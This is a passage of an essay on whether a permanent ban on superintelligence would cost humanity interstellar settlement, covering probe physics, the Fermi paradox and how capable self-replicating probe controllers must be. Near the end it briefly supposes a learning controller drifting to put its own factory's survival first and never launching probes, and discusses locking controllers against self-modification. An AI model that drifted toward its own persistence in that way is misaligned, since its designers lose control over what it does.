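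In his paper on singletons, Bostrom judges it more likely than not that life from Earth will eventually form one. He points to the long trend from hunter-gatherer bands to city-states, nation states and international organizations, and thinks better surveillance and reliable lie detection could help. The trend is real, but it has not come close to producing a singleton. The United Nations, which he considers one of the two most ambitious attempts so far, cannot tax anyone or stop its strongest members from going to war.

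A world that had permanently banned superintelligence would be in a better position, because it would already have solved one very hard coordination problem. The same institutions might help it manage arms races or engineered diseases. But an agency that inspects data centers would have no power over biology laboratories, and restraint with one technology doesn't guarantee restraint with others.

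A singleton could also keep a bad policy indefinitely, because it has no outside competitors. Bostrom notes that when one state stagnates, others may overtake it, invade it or attract its citizens. One bad policy might be to keep everyone at home. A world government with independent space colonies within reach is not a singleton by Bostrom's definition, and colonists many light years away could build superintelligence in defiance of the ban. A government determined to enforce the ban forever would therefore have reason to stop colonists from leaving.

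Launching the probes does not itself require a singleton. Armstrong and Sandberg argue that a few willing groups would be enough, such as space enthusiasts, some religious communities, or people trying to escape a government they dislike. As a civilization's energy supply grows, smaller and smaller groups have enough energy for the project. Civilization needs coordination mainly to stay alive and free until such groups can launch. That might take a few centuries of luck and reasonable behavior, which is much less than the permanent wisdom Bostrom's definition seems to demand.

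### Beckstead's review of the evidence

In a 2014 review for the Global Priorities Project, Beckstead asked whether people will eventually be able to settle other stars. He set no time limit and assumed "business as usual", with no major catastrophe or unexpected reversal of global trends. He spent only 36 hours on the review and relied heavily on Wikipedia and on interviews with Sandberg, the physicist Geoffrey Landis, Mars Society founder Robert Zubrin, and Stross, the only one of the four who was pessimistic.

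Zubrin was the most confident. He told Beckstead that he saw no insurmountable obstacles and could not think of any remotely plausible discovery, consistent with known physics, that would make settlement impossible. He believes known technologies could propel a ship at a few percent of the speed of light, and that 200 more years of growth at the historical rate would provide enough energy. At 2.3% a year, the world's energy use would grow about a hundredfold in that time, so the 5,000-tonne ship would need about two weeks of the world's supply instead of four years' worth. Zubrin expects flesh-and-blood humans to live in other solar systems one day, perhaps after self-copying robots have prepared the way.

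Landis was more cautious. An interstellar ship may have to work for hundreds or even tens of thousands of years, which few machines can do now. Repair systems might solve the problem, but he was not sure anyone could build them. He also thought the Fermi paradox might point to an obstacle that nobody has noticed.

Beckstead concluded that the best-informed people expect settlement to become possible and have sensible reasons. He found no book or scientific paper arguing that it is impossible in principle, and the critical articles were often careless. One critic compared hitting a grain of salt at high speed to encountering a hydrogen bomb. Beckstead calculated that a one-milligram grain would strike a ship moving at a tenth of light speed with the energy of about 100 kilograms of TNT, which some bunkers can withstand.

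Perhaps only enthusiasts write books about space colonization, in which case the books could miss good objections. Beckstead replied that NASA researchers would probably know of any. But he also reported Landis's remark that most people at NASA have not thought deeply about the question, so they are unlikely to have found the objections.

A reader of the review also objected that if each of seven things has a 10% chance of going wrong, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9⁷, or 52%. The reply was that the risks are not independent. Slowing down is much the same problem as speeding up, and settlers who can build a civilization in a hostile place can probably also keep their equipment working on the way.

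Later work on propulsion fits Beckstead's conclusion. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (2014) notes that existing probes travel at about a ten-thousandth of the speed of light, and treats this as an extreme lower limit on what future engineers could achieve. According to *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025), the choice of engine changes the time needed to settle the galaxy by a factor of only about 100. *Pulsars as natural launchers of interstellar probes* (2026) still treats energy as the main obstacle, and investigates whether a civilization could save most of that energy by using pulsars, which are rapidly spinning dead stars, to accelerate its probes.

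The larger gap in Beckstead's review concerns AI. He thought building a civilization on arrival was the most uncertain step. His intuition was that machines able to do essentially everything humans do could build one even in a very hostile place, but he had found little detailed discussion of how. Sandberg had pointed him to a study of a self-copying lunar factory, but he had not yet looked at it closely. He left for further research whether the necessary AI and robotics were feasible and how likely anyone was to develop them.

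His assumption of business as usual also leaves out a permanent ban, which might prohibit the machines he was counting on. Sandberg told Beckstead that settlement is especially likely to be possible if people can build artificial general intelligence and factories that work atom by atom, but that he thinks it is possible even if they can build neither. Under a strict ban, settlement would depend on his being right about the second case.

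## The case that nobody will settle the stars

If no civilization can ever settle another star, humanity would lose nothing beyond the solar system by permanently banning superintelligence. Few people argue that such settlement is impossible for any civilization. The best-known skeptics mostly argue that living people will never make the trip, which doesn't rule out sending machines.

The science writer Ed Regis is the most dismissive of them. In *Interstellar Travel as Delusional Fantasy* (2015), he calls the crewed starship a "pathological technology", meaning one whose supporters ignore or play down its dangers. In a review of Regis's later book *Starbound* (2024), Ernest Davis took its thesis to be that there is no reason to believe human interstellar travel is possible.

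The novelist Kim Stanley Robinson is less absolute. His novel *Aurora* (2015) follows a ship whose passengers fail to settle another planetary system, after which some of them struggle home. In Scientific American's *What Will It Take for Humans to Colonize the Milky Way?*, he calls such a voyage "not an outright impossibility" but says its chances are very poor. In *A City on Mars*, Kelly and Zach Weinersmith are skeptical about settling even Mars or the Moon. They mainly doubt that people could live there soon, and they would rather wait and do more research than give up the idea.

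### Keeping a crew alive

Robinson's main argument is that a ship large enough to keep its crew alive is probably too large to make the trip. A crew that travels for centuries needs an ecosystem of plants, animals and microbes that recycles everything. A larger ship has a more stable ecosystem, but it also needs more fuel to slow down.

The two requirements conflict less than he suggests. A ship's speed and engine determine its ratio of fuel to ship mass, so an ark ten times as heavy needs about ten times as much fuel. This makes a large ark harder to launch, but not impossible. *A Science Critique of Aurora by Kim Stanley Robinson* (Baxter, Benford and Miller 2015) estimates that the novel's ship weighs 74 million tons and that the lasers launching it would use about 100,000 terawatts for 60 years. Humanity generates far less power than that, but the Sun puts out nearly four billion times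 that amount. A civilization with even a poor Dyson swarm could power the launch.

Baxter and colleagues think maintaining a closed ecology for long periods may prove more daunting than propulsion, and concede that nobody yet knows how to do it. In Robinson's novel, unexpected chemical reactions lock up trace elements that the crew needs. Each of the ship's 24 habitats has about four square kilometers of living space, while a single wolf pack may roam over 35. Robinson adds that people depend on vast numbers of microbes that evolved under Earth's gravity and chemistry, and that no one can be sure in advance which substitutes would work.

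However, people can test an ark without leaving the solar system. Robinson himself recommends running one in orbit around the Sun, where its crew could get spare parts and help. If it failed after 80 years, engineers could find out why and build another. A patient civilization could keep trying for thousands of years before sending anyone to the stars.

Robinson argues that settlers would face further trouble on arrival. A planet with life might poison or infect them, and a lifeless one would take centuries to make habitable. The aging ark would have to keep working all that time. Baxter and colleagues question whether even thousands of years would matter in a galaxy billions of years old. Settlers who already knew how to live in an ark could also build more arks from asteroids instead of settling planets.

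Regis and Robinson also worry about life on board. Regis lists epidemics, boredom, religious fanaticism, mutiny and civil war, with no hope of rescue. Robinson expects that the need to control births and assign jobs would produce something like a totalitarian state, and later generations would live in it without ever having agreed to. These are good reasons not to send people, and a decent civilization might decide against it, but they don't show that every attempt would fail.

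None of these problems affects a ship without passengers. Paul Gilster, who writes the blog Centauri Dreams, is close to the "never" camp on human crews but thinks intelligent instruments will always have the advantage on such long missions. In *Is Interstellar Flight Inevitable?* (2023), he calls exploration by intelligent machines a rational alternative while human biology remains such an obstacle. If the skeptics are right only about crews, settlement depends on machines that can work unsupervised, and a ban on those machines would prevent it.

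### Dust at a tenth of the speed of light

Dust is a danger to machines and people alike. Regis cites a study by Tom Gingell, of Science Applications International Corporation, for the claim that hitting even a small particle at relativistic speed would be like an H-bomb explosion. A one-milligram grain striking a ship at a tenth of light speed has a kinetic energy of

½ × 10⁻⁶ × (3 × 10⁷)² = 4.5 × 10⁸ joules.

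The 100 kilograms of TNT in Beckstead's review for the Global Priorities Project would release about 4.2 × 10⁸ joules, at 4.2 × 10⁶ joules per kilogram. A one-megaton bomb releases ten million times as much energy. For a milligram of material to hit the ship with that much energy, the ship would have to travel at more than 99.99999% of light speed.

A blast of 100 kilograms of TNT could still wreck a spacecraft. A ship weighing thousands of tonnes might carry a shield thick enough to survive it, but a probe weighing a few grams could not. But a one-milligram grain would be nearly a millimeter across, and most interstellar grains are less than a thousandth as wide. *Project Icarus* (2010), a review of the conditions a probe would meet on the way to the nearest stars, calculates that a grain with a radius of one micrometer delivers only 4.5 joules at this speed. One with a radius of 100 micrometers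 delivers 4.5 million joules, about as much as a kilogram of TNT. Over six light years, ordinary dust would wear away about five kilograms of shielding per square meter, or a little over two millimeters of graphite.

More recent work is consistent with this. The astronomer Coryn Bailer-Jones, in *The Physics of Interstellar Travel* (2026), cites simulations by Hoang and colleagues in *The interaction of relativistic spacecrafts with the interstellar medium* (2016). The simulations suggest that about a centimeter of graphite or quartz would protect a craft from all but the largest grains at 5% to 10% of light speed, though nobody has done experiments at those speeds. Bailer-Jones considers very large grains impossible to shield against and proposes sending a swarm, so that the loss of a few craft would not end the mission. A long, thin craft would also hit fewer grains.

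The main uncertainty is how common the large grains are, since *Project Icarus* notes that astronomers do not know the maximum size of grains near the Sun. Protection is less certain at higher speeds. *Radiation conditions in relativistic interstellar flight* (2020) states that no theory describes how a grain moving near light speed collides with a solid target, and that a ship might need a thick, massive bulge in front. But a ship can go more slowly. At 1% of light speed, the one-milligram grain would hit with the energy of about one kilogram of TNT, and the trip to Proxima Centauri would take 420 years. Dust therefore limits how fast ships can go and how many arrive, but it doesn't make the trip impossible.

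### Machines that must last

A slower ship has to work longer, and this is a problem for machines too. Voyager 1 has operated for nearly 50 years and will probably stop within a few years. At its present speed, it would need 77,000 years to cover the distance to Proxima Centauri. Landis's doubt about repair systems applies to voyages of that length, though Sandberg considered this a solvable engineering problem.

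Travel within the Milky Way may not require such endurance. At 5% of light speed, the 84-year trip to Proxima Centauri is less than twice Voyager's working life so far. On arrival, the ship could use local material to repair itself or build a replacement. The expansion could also continue even if many ships failed. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* points out that self-copying probes keep spreading as long as they replicate faster than they fail. If each settlement launched ten ships and lost eight, the other two would still found new settlements. Error-correcting codes could keep mistakes from building up in the stored designs.

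Other galaxies would be much harder to settle. On the five-million-year voyage to Andromeda, a ship would find almost nothing to mine, and nobody has built a machine that has worked for even 5,000 years. Sending more ships would help only if each had some reasonable chance of surviving. So even if the skeptics are wrong about the Milky Way, they could be right about other galaxies, and humanity would then lose nearly all of the cosmic endowment.

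The astronomer Bailer-Jones thinks patient work can solve such problems. *Interstellar Travel* (2026), a post about Bailer-Jones's textbook, admits that shielding, navigation, power and communication are challenges "for which we currently do not have the solutions", but maintains that physics shows they are solvable. Funding and commitment are less certain. In 2016, the billionaire Yuri Milner announced Breakthrough Starshot, a plan to send tiny probes to another star at a fifth of light speed. *Voyage to Nowhere* (Scoles, 2025) reports that the project has quietly disappeared. Its disappearance supports Stross's doubts about who would pay for such a project, but is not evidence that the project was physically impossible.

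### A limit on technology and curiosity

The astronomer Robin Corbet proposes in *A Less Terrifying Universe?* (2025) that every civilization's technology levels off somewhat above what humans have now. Huge projects such as Dyson swarms would then be impossible or pointless, and no civilization would colonize a large part of the galaxy, "even using robotic probes".

Corbet accepts that people may be able to reach the nearest stars with technology not much better than today's, but argues that they will lose interest in going further. Each new star system teaches explorers less than the one before, while they continue to fear that their self-copying probes will turn on them. In one example, the Milky Way has 100,000 civilizations, and each stops exploring after meeting 100 others. At a thousandth of the speed of light, a civilization reaches that point in about 1.85 million years, having explored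 roughly 0.1% of the galaxy.

Even 0.1% of the Milky Way is about 250 million stars. The argument also assumes that scientific knowledge is the only benefit of exploring. A civilization that wanted somewhere to live, or energy to run its computers, would not lose interest just because the hundredth planetary system resembled the first. Corbet says the argument's weakest point is that it requires either enough civilizations to bore one another or a decision by all of them against self-copying probes. A single civilization that kept sending such probes could fill the galaxy.

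### The silence of the sky

There may be an obstacle that nobody has thought of, as Landis suspected. He reasoned from the Fermi paradox that if settlement were possible, settlers from elsewhere should already have reached the solar system.

Recent work strengthens this argument. Kipping (2026), in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, models machines that appear at random in different galaxies and spread on their own at a fixed speed. At a tenth of light speed, they would have filled half the universe by now if they had started in about one galaxy in a million. Near light speed, one in a billion would be enough. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that automated industry makes the puzzle harder to solve, because it would make probes cheap enough for many civilizations to send.

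One proposed explanation for why we see no alien civilizations is that they don't last long. *Constraining the Lifespan of Intelligent Technological Civilization in the Galaxy* (2026) calculates that several could exist in the Milky Way and never meet if each lasted between 5,000 and 100,000 years. But Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, object that such an explanation must hold almost without exception. If there had been 10,000 civilizations and 99% of them had destroyed themselves, 100 would remain, and any one could have spread. The same objection applies to theories that every civilization chooses to stay at home, but not to the theory that settling other stars is physically impossible, because that would stop them all.

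It also does not apply if hardly anyone else ever existed. Sandberg and colleagues argue that the paradox comes mostly from treating guesses as known quantities. In their simplest example, nine factors multiply to give the chance that a civilization arises at a star, and each factor could be anywhere from 0 to 0.2. Setting every factor to its average of 0.1 gives a chance of one in a billion. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then contain about 100 civilizations, and the probability that it contains none is less than 10⁻⁴³. But if the nine factors vary independently across their whole ranges, the galaxy is empty in about 21% of cases, because a few very low values are enough to make civilizations rare.

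Sandberg and colleagues then repeated the exercise with published estimates of the real factors. These imply about a 30% chance that humanity is alone in the Milky Way and a 10% chance that it is alone in the observable universe. They think even these estimates understate the uncertainty, since nobody knows how easily life begins. The economist Robin Hanson calls whatever makes expanding civilizations so rare the Great Filter. If the filter is the origin of life, humanity has already passed it, and the empty sky is no reason to doubt that starships can work.

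Intelligent life may be common. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2024) challenges a well-known argument that it is rare because human evolution depended on several very unlikely steps. But Sandberg and colleagues' argument requires only serious uncertainty about how common intelligent life is.

A short calculation shows how much the silence helps the skeptics. Suppose someone initially gives a 10% probability to settlement being impossible. If it is impossible, nobody will have reached the solar system. If it is possible, suppose there is a 30% chance that nobody will have done so, because no other civilization arose close enough and early enough. The probability that settlement is impossible then rises to

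0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.3) ≈ 27%.

If the 30% were only 10%, the answer would be 53%. The silence is therefore evidence that settlement is impossible, but the rarer intelligent life is likely to be, the weaker that evidence is. It would be weaker still if, as Kipping assumes in his model, regions that machines have taken over produce no new observers. People would then find themselves in an untouched region even if much of the universe had been settled.

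### What the skeptical view implies for a ban

If no civilization can settle the stars, humanity cannot do it with either superintelligence or tool AI. The skeptical view therefore doesn't support either side of the dispute over whether superintelligence is necessary, but it reduces what both sides think is at stake. For example, someone who thinks there is a 90% chance that the stars are out of reach for everyone should divide the expected interstellar loss by ten, both for a ban and for human extinction.

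For a longtermist who adds up lives, however, cutting the chance of settlement by a factor of ten or even a hundred changes little. On the figures used earlier, the chance of settling the Virgo Supercluster would have to fall to one in 10¹⁷ for the expected number of lives there to be as small as the number on Earth. Neither the engineering objections nor the lack of evidence for alien civilizations can justify anything close to that much confidence that nobody will settle it.

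A ban could also cause a large loss within the solar system. By Bostrom's estimates, a planet-sized computer powered by the Sun could run 10²⁵ human minds at once, without any interstellar travel. If only superintelligence could build such a computer, a permanent ban would forfeit it even if the stars were out of reach. On Corbet's version of the skeptical view, a ban would not cause that loss either, because no civilization ever builds on such a scale.

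## How much intelligence a self-replicating probe needs

Human crews could perhaps settle the Milky Way, but reaching the rest of the cosmic endowment requires machines that can start work on their own after millions of years in space. If those machines must be superintelligent, a permanent ban on superintelligence would confine humanity to one galaxy at most. If a fairly simple program can run them, the need to run them is no reason to give up the ban.

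### Copying without understanding

The mathematician John von Neumann worked out the logic of self-copying machines in the 1940s and 1950s. He had to get around an old objection, which *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982) lists among the common arguments against such machines. The objection is that a machine needs a description of itself to build a copy, but that description is part of the machine, so it must also contain a description of the description, and so on forever.

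Von Neumann's answer was to use the description twice, first as instructions to follow and then as data to copy. His universal constructor has a builder, a copier, a controller and a description. The builder can make any machine from a fixed set of parts, given the right instructions. The copier duplicates instructions without interpreting them. The controller runs the builder, then the copier, then puts the duplicate into the new machine and switches it on. The description covers the builder, copier and controller but leaves itself out, which ends the regress. Living cells do much the same with DNA, which they read to make proteins and copy when they divide.

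In one version of von Neumann's self-replicating machine, the machine moves about among spare parts. It picks up a part, checks whether its instructions call for that part, and puts it back if they don't. Freitas and Gilbreath write that the machine works "without really understanding what it is doing". *A Self-Reproducing Interstellar Probe* (Freitas, 1980) describes von Neumann's simplest worked example as a box of 80 by 400 squares on a grid, with a tail of 150,000 squares for the instructions.

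So copying in itself takes no intelligence. But a probe at another star will find rock, ice and gas instead of spare parts, and making parts from these raw materials may be much harder to do by rote.

### The work on arrival

*Galactic exploration by directed Self-Replicating Probes* (2012) suggests thinking of the replicator as a team of different robots that can together make another team, rather than as the single, bacterium-like machine people tend to imagine. This makes the problem easier, since a digging robot needs no knowledge of chemistry. The table gives a rough judgment of what each job requires.

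| Job | What would probably be enough | What might require general problem-solving |
|---|---|---|
| Navigate | Fixed procedures | Very little, since orbits follow known laws |
| Brake | Fixed procedures | An engine fault during the burn |
| Find ore | Narrow AI that interprets images and spectra | Minerals unlike any in the solar system |
| Refine it | Fixed procedures for known minerals | An impurity that spoils the process |
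| Build machines | Fixed procedures, with narrow AI to handle parts | Replacing a scarce material with another |
| Repair them | Narrow AI for known faults | Faults that nobody foresaw |
| Copy the software | Fixed procedures | Nothing |
| Launch new probes | Fixed procedures | Very little, once the launcher works |

Most of the difficulty is in refining, building and repair. *Artificial Intelligence for Interstellar Travel* (2018) identifies the main challenge for the probe's AI as adapting the design to the resources of each star system. Freitas's probe, for example, needs about 64,000 tonnes of molybdenum, and extracting that metal accounts for two thirds of all the ore its factory must process. A more capable AI might reduce the mining by redesigning the engine to use a more common metal, but a simple controller could keep the original design and process the extra ore.

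Digging more does not help when a machine breaks in a new way. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* quotes a workshop on space manufacturing, which concluded that people on Earth could control many jobs by radio. The workshop considered only the repairman indispensable in space, because the technology of the day could not replace him "in every eventuality".

### NASA's lunar factory

In 1980 a NASA summer study designed a factory that could copy itself on the Moon. As Freitas and Zachary (1981) describe it, a 100-ton "seed" lands with robots. Some melt the soil into paving slabs, while others dig up ore and carry it to the chemical plant. Other machines make parts and assemble them under a roof of solar cells. After a year of setting up, the seed can make 100 tons of its own components each year. If every copy did the same, there would be 1,024 factories after 11 years.

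The full description of the seed takes up 272 billion bits, or 34 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary phone. Freitas and Zachary call their numbers crude estimates, but a spacecraft could carry the description even if it were a hundred times larger.

A harder requirement is closure, the ability of a factory to make everything it is made of. Suppose that making each kind of part requires, on average, *r* new kinds of part, each of which requires *r* more. A factory that begins with 1,000 kinds then needs

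1,000 × (1 + *r* + *r*² + …) = 1,000 ÷ (1 − *r*)

kinds in all. If *r* is 0.5, the list ends at 2,000. If *r* is 1 or more, it never ends. The world's industry has closure, since its machines make all its other machines, but Freitas and Zachary say that nobody knows how small a self-sufficient machine economy could be.

Studies found that related space factories could make 90% to 96% of what they needed, with Earth supplying the remaining "vitamin parts", such as microchips and ball bearings. People on Earth could also supply the missing intelligence for a factory on the Moon, because a radio signal takes less than three seconds to get there and back. A probe at another star could not rely on Earth for either.

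### Freitas's interstellar probe

Freitas's probe carries a 443-tonne seed, the source of the 500-tonne replicator in Armstrong and Sandberg's calculations. The seed lands on a small moon of a giant planet and grows over 500 years into a factory of 346,000 tonnes with 13 types of robot. The factory then takes another 500 years to build and fuel one new probe. Without growing first, the seed would need 390,000 years to build a probe.

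Even so slow a machine could multiply quickly by cosmic standards. Suppose that every settled star system sends out one probe every 500 years, so that the number of settled systems doubles each time. Thirty-seven doublings give

2³⁷ ≈ 1.4 × 10¹¹,

or more than 100 billion systems, in 37 × 500 = 18,500 years plus travel time. On Freitas's own figures, though, each system takes 1,000 years to produce its first probe and 500 for each later one. The totals then follow the Fibonacci sequence (1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on), and they pass 100 billion after 54 steps, or 27,000 years.

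Travel takes far longer than either figure. At 12% of the speed of light, a probe needs more than 800,000 years to cross the 100,000 light years of the Milky Way. If probes stop to copy themselves every six light years, the crossing takes about 17.5 million years. Freitas estimates that exploring the whole galaxy would take roughly 10 million years. A less intelligent controller that needed several extra centuries for each copy would lengthen these times, but the galaxy will last for billions of years.

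Armstrong and Sandberg describe the design as needing only "basic AI", but Freitas called for much more. He based his probe on Daedalus, a British study of an uncrewed starship whose computers were supposed to be capable of "lateral thinking and intuition". He expected his probe's computers to be at least ten times as complicated, because they had to plan a factory, run it for centuries and respond to emergencies. His paper is therefore poor evidence that basic AI would be enough. It isn't strong evidence that more is needed either, because he never shows which of these jobs requires intuition.

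Making the electronics may be as hard as controlling the factory. Freitas estimates that robots making electronics produce about 1/1,600 as much per second as robots of the same weight making ordinary parts. At first, it seemed the chip-making robots alone would have to weigh 709 tonnes, much more than the whole seed. He solved this by having some of them spend 267 years making more robots before they made any electronics.

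### Recent designs

The most detailed recent design, proposed in *Near-Term Self-replicating Probes* (Borgue and Hein, 2020), is much less ambitious. The probe would weigh under 100 kilograms, mine asteroids and print metal parts, copying about 70% of its own mass. Each copy would need about 23 kilograms of chips, sensors and solar cells from Earth, so copying would stop when these ran out. The probe could not leave the solar system, because asteroids contain too little uranium to power it far from the Sun.

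Borgue and Hein list AI, 3D printing and asteroid mining as the three technologies holding back a complete replicator. They thought the AI of 2020 could not run a large automated factory, and that landing and navigating without help would take something like artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the full range of human mental abilities. They therefore kept the probe small enough for people on Earth to manage.

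That judgment about AI in 2020 is out of date. AI agents in 2026 often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they test and correct their work as they go. Robots have improved too, but they still handle many unfamiliar situations badly. Nobody has shown that an AI can keep a mine and a chip plant running without human help for even one year, let alone 500.

Spacecraft already act alone for short periods. In 2020 NASA's OSIRIS-REx guided itself down to the asteroid Bennu by comparing camera images with a stored map, because a signal from Earth took about 18 minutes to arrive. The Perseverance rover finds its own way around rocks on Mars. In both cases, people chose the destination and could study a fault for days before sending new instructions.

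The engineer Alex Ellery is more optimistic than most, as the title of his 2022 paper, *Self-replicating probes are imminent*, shows. He reasons that humans are already developing the technology, according to Centauri Dreams' *Probing the Galaxy* (2022). *Self-Replication Technology for Ubiquitous Space Exploration* (2024) proposes a 10-tonne seed that grows to 100 tonnes before copying itself, and cites significant advances since the NASA study.

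The hardware is still a long way from that. Space Settlement Progress' *Self-replicating "living" machines for lunar settlement* describes a 3D printer, central to Ellery's research, that can print some of its own plastic parts. He hopes it will eventually make most of its parts, including metal ones, while Earth supplies the electronics. Full autonomy will probably need considerable advances in AI, according to the same article. Centauri Dreams' *Building an Interstellar Philosophy* (2025) calls a von Neumann probe far beyond present capabilities. "Imminent" may be right for a machine that receives its chips from Earth, but it looks much too hopeful for one that makes its own chips out of rock.

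### Bacteria and acorns

Living things are the best evidence that replicators can be simple, since bacteria and oaks reproduce without thinking. Armstrong and Sandberg point to the bacterium *E. coli*, which weighs less than a trillionth of a gram and copies itself in a wide range of conditions. An acorn can weigh as little as one gram, and it uses sunlight to build an oak, which is in effect a very large factory for making acorns.

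However, both evolved for surroundings much like those they live in now. An oak depends on liquid water, air and soil that other organisms helped to make. An acorn would freeze on an asteroid. Armstrong and Sandberg accept that a replicator would probably face a less hospitable environment, but they note that roots already extract many kinds of material from the ground and that a probe could also carry lasers and chemical instruments.

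An asteroid is also a simpler environment than a forest, with no weather or predators, and the laws of chemistry are the same at every star. Engineers could practice on the more than one million asteroids in the solar system, but they could not be sure that these were typical, since nobody has sampled an asteroid in another planetary system.

A replicator also doesn't have to succeed everywhere. Probes keep spreading as long as they copy themselves faster than they fail. Freitas suggests that a factory might last 5,000 years and launch nine probes. If so, a success rate of just over 11% is enough. With a controller that abandoned the attempt whenever it encountered something unfamiliar, probes could still settle a large part of the galaxy. This works only if failures are mostly due to local bad luck. If the designers overlooked a problem that occurs in every system, all nine probes would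 fail.

### Intelligence at home and intelligence aboard

A self-replicating probe could be far less intelligent than the people who designed it. While still on Earth, they can write a procedure for each problem they foresee, and the probe's controller can look it up. Similarly, an acorn contains no knowledge of how to design an oak. It only carries out a design that evolution produced through an enormous number of failures.

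A probe would have plenty of room for such procedures. Each of the six memory stores on Freitas's probe holds about 9 × 10¹² bits. In 1980 he allowed nine tonnes for each store, but a memory card can now hold that many bits. At the density of DNA, all six stores would weigh less than a tenth of a microgram.

Designers could also test the whole process before launch. Freitas suggests letting a probe copy itself in the solar system first, but he worries that people might not want to wait a thousand years for the result. Designers could run many shorter trials at once, with different ores, broken machines and missing parts, and add each solution to the library. Tool AI is well suited to this work because people would set the problems and check the designs.

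If the designers fail to foresee enough of the problems a probe will meet, its controller will need some ability to solve new ones, though no more than the human crew it replaces. The required intelligence therefore lies somewhere between that of a bacterium with excellent instructions and that of a capable engineering team. Current evidence does not narrow the range much further.

### Waiting for an answer from Earth

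A probe that got stuck could ask Earth for help, but no signal travels faster than light. The exchange would take about 8.5 years from Proxima Centauri and five million years from Andromeda.

At the nearest stars, this delay would be manageable. Freitas's replicator takes 1,000 years to produce its first copy. If it stopped 20 times to wait for help from Earth, that would add only 170 years. Engineers on Earth would have time to build a replica of the broken machine, try several repairs and send back instructions for the one that worked. The controller would have to keep the factory safe in the meantime, much as today's spacecraft shut down nonessential systems and wait after a serious fault.

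Help from Earth becomes useless farther out, because a probe 1,000 light years away would wait 2,000 years for each answer. If people followed the probes from star to star, however, the nearest engineers might never be more than a decade or two away. Humans could slowly direct probes across the Milky Way like this, but the first probe to reach another galaxy would have to work without human help.

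That probe would probably be an agent, since it would choose its own actions over a long period to pursue a goal. A probe that surveys a thousand asteroids, picks the best and changes its plan when a drill breaks is clearly an agent, while one that follows a fixed list of instructions barely qualifies. Designers could still limit the probe's goal, for example by telling each probe to make ten copies and then stop, and by giving each lineage a counter that ends copying after a set number of generations.

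An agent that settles galaxies need not be superintelligent. It needs competence in mining, chemistry, manufacturing and repair, but not in diplomacy, law or persuasion, which are useless on an empty asteroid. Each copy could be quite ordinary, because the enormous achievement would come from the number of copies and how long they worked. An intelligent opponent would change this, but there is none on an uninhabited asteroid.

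### Copying errors and drifting goals

Copying errors might gradually change a probe that copies itself thousands of times. Bostrom proposes protecting the control software with error-correcting codes and proofreading it when it is copied. Freitas described a simple version in 1980. His probe carries six copies of its building instructions and buries three on the far side of the moon in case of disaster. Its computers read two copies at a time and use a third to settle any disagreement.

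A rough calculation shows how well this works. Suppose that each stored bit has one chance in ten billion of suffering damage before the next copy. A single store of 9 × 10¹² bits would then pass on about 900 errors. A two-out-of-three vote goes wrong only when two stores have damage at the same position, so the expected number of errors per copy is

3 × (10⁻¹⁰)² × 9 × 10¹² ≈ 3 × 10⁻⁷.

Crossing the galaxy in hops of six light years takes about 17,000 generations. The chance of one or more wrong bits over that whole line of descent would be about half a percent. With billions of lines, a few errors would still occur. To catch them, a probe could calculate a checksum, a short number that depends on every bit in the file, and not start a copy whose checksum was wrong. A random error would have about a 1 in 10⁷⁷ chance of passing a 256-bit check.

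Freitas estimates that significant evolution through mutation would take about a million generations, or a billion years. He calculates that probes could evolve in a million to ten million years if they met and exchanged instructions, as in sexual reproduction. Designers who wanted faithful copies would prevent such exchanges. *Slingshot Dynamics for Self Replicating Probes and the Effect on Exploration Timescales* (2013) argues that even if mutated probes tried to prey on the others, a predator no faster than its prey would struggle to catch it.

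Even if its software is copied and stored without error, a controller that learns from experience may come to behave differently. For instance, one that learned to put the factory's survival first might never launch probes. The safest remedy is to give each new probe the original software and none of its parent's learned habits. Each generation would then have to repeat earlier discoveries, unless the controller can pass on facts about ores and repairs separately from its goals. A simple controller that cannot revise its goals avoids this risk of drift.

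Machine-checked proofs could help with the software. In 2009 researchers completed a proof that seL4, a small operating system kernel, meets its specification. The proof took about 20 person-years, but AI is now making such work take far less labor. Engineers might use the same method to prove that a controller will never start a copy that fails its checksum. They could not prove that its plan for an unfamiliar asteroid would succeed, because that would require an exact specification of an asteroid nobody has seen.

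A mistake in the original design would be the most serious kind, since every copy would repeat it. The headline of Universe Today's *Before we Develop Self-Replicating Machines to Explore the Universe* recommends working out how to switch such machines off before building them. A radio command would take 2.5 million years to reach Andromeda, so any limit on what the probes do there has to be built in before launch.

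### Whether a ban would cover the controller

A ban on superintelligence alone would allow all of these controllers, since even one as capable as a good engineering team would fall well short of superintelligence.

People who wanted the ban to last would still worry about a general problem-solver, because it could presumably do AI research too. As with emulated humans, enough copies working together might amount to a superintelligence. Designers could reduce this danger by leaving AI research out of its library, locking its software against changes and limiting how many controllers may work together. Inspectors could check these safeguards before launch but not afterward.

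A controller that relies on stored procedures would be much easier to approve, because inspectors could examine everything it could do. A broader ban on autonomous AI might, depending on its wording, forbid the general problem-solver but allow this simpler controller. Settling other galaxies would then depend on whether people and tool AI could foresee enough of a probe's problems before it left.

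## What a late start or slower ships would cost

A civilization that settled other galaxies without superintelligence would probably start later, because its engineers would need longer to design the machines. It might also have slower ships. It would lose very little of the cosmic endowment by starting late, but it could lose more than 99% if its ships stayed slow forever.

### Why galaxies slip out of reach

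Gravity holds our Local Group of galaxies together, but the space between such groups is expanding at an accelerating rate. In the standard model of cosmology, dark energy, an unknown form of energy that fills all of space, will eventually double the distances between groups about every 12 billion years.

A light signal sent today will therefore make slower and slower progress from galaxy to galaxy. Comoving distance is a convenient way to measure this, because it factors out the expansion and gives each galaxy a nearly fixed value. Light now covers one comoving light year per year. Once distances have doubled it will cover only half a light year per year, and after the next doubling only a quarter. If every doubling took exactly 12 billion years, starting now, the signal could never get farther than

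12 billion ÷ ln 2 ≈ 17.3 billion light years,

no matter how long it traveled. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, does the sum with the measured history of the expansion and finds a limit of 16.5 billion light years. About 20 billion galaxies lie within it.

A signal sent a year from now will miss the first year's progress, so the limit shrinks by one light year per year. The volume of a sphere depends on the cube of its radius, so the share of the volume lost each year is

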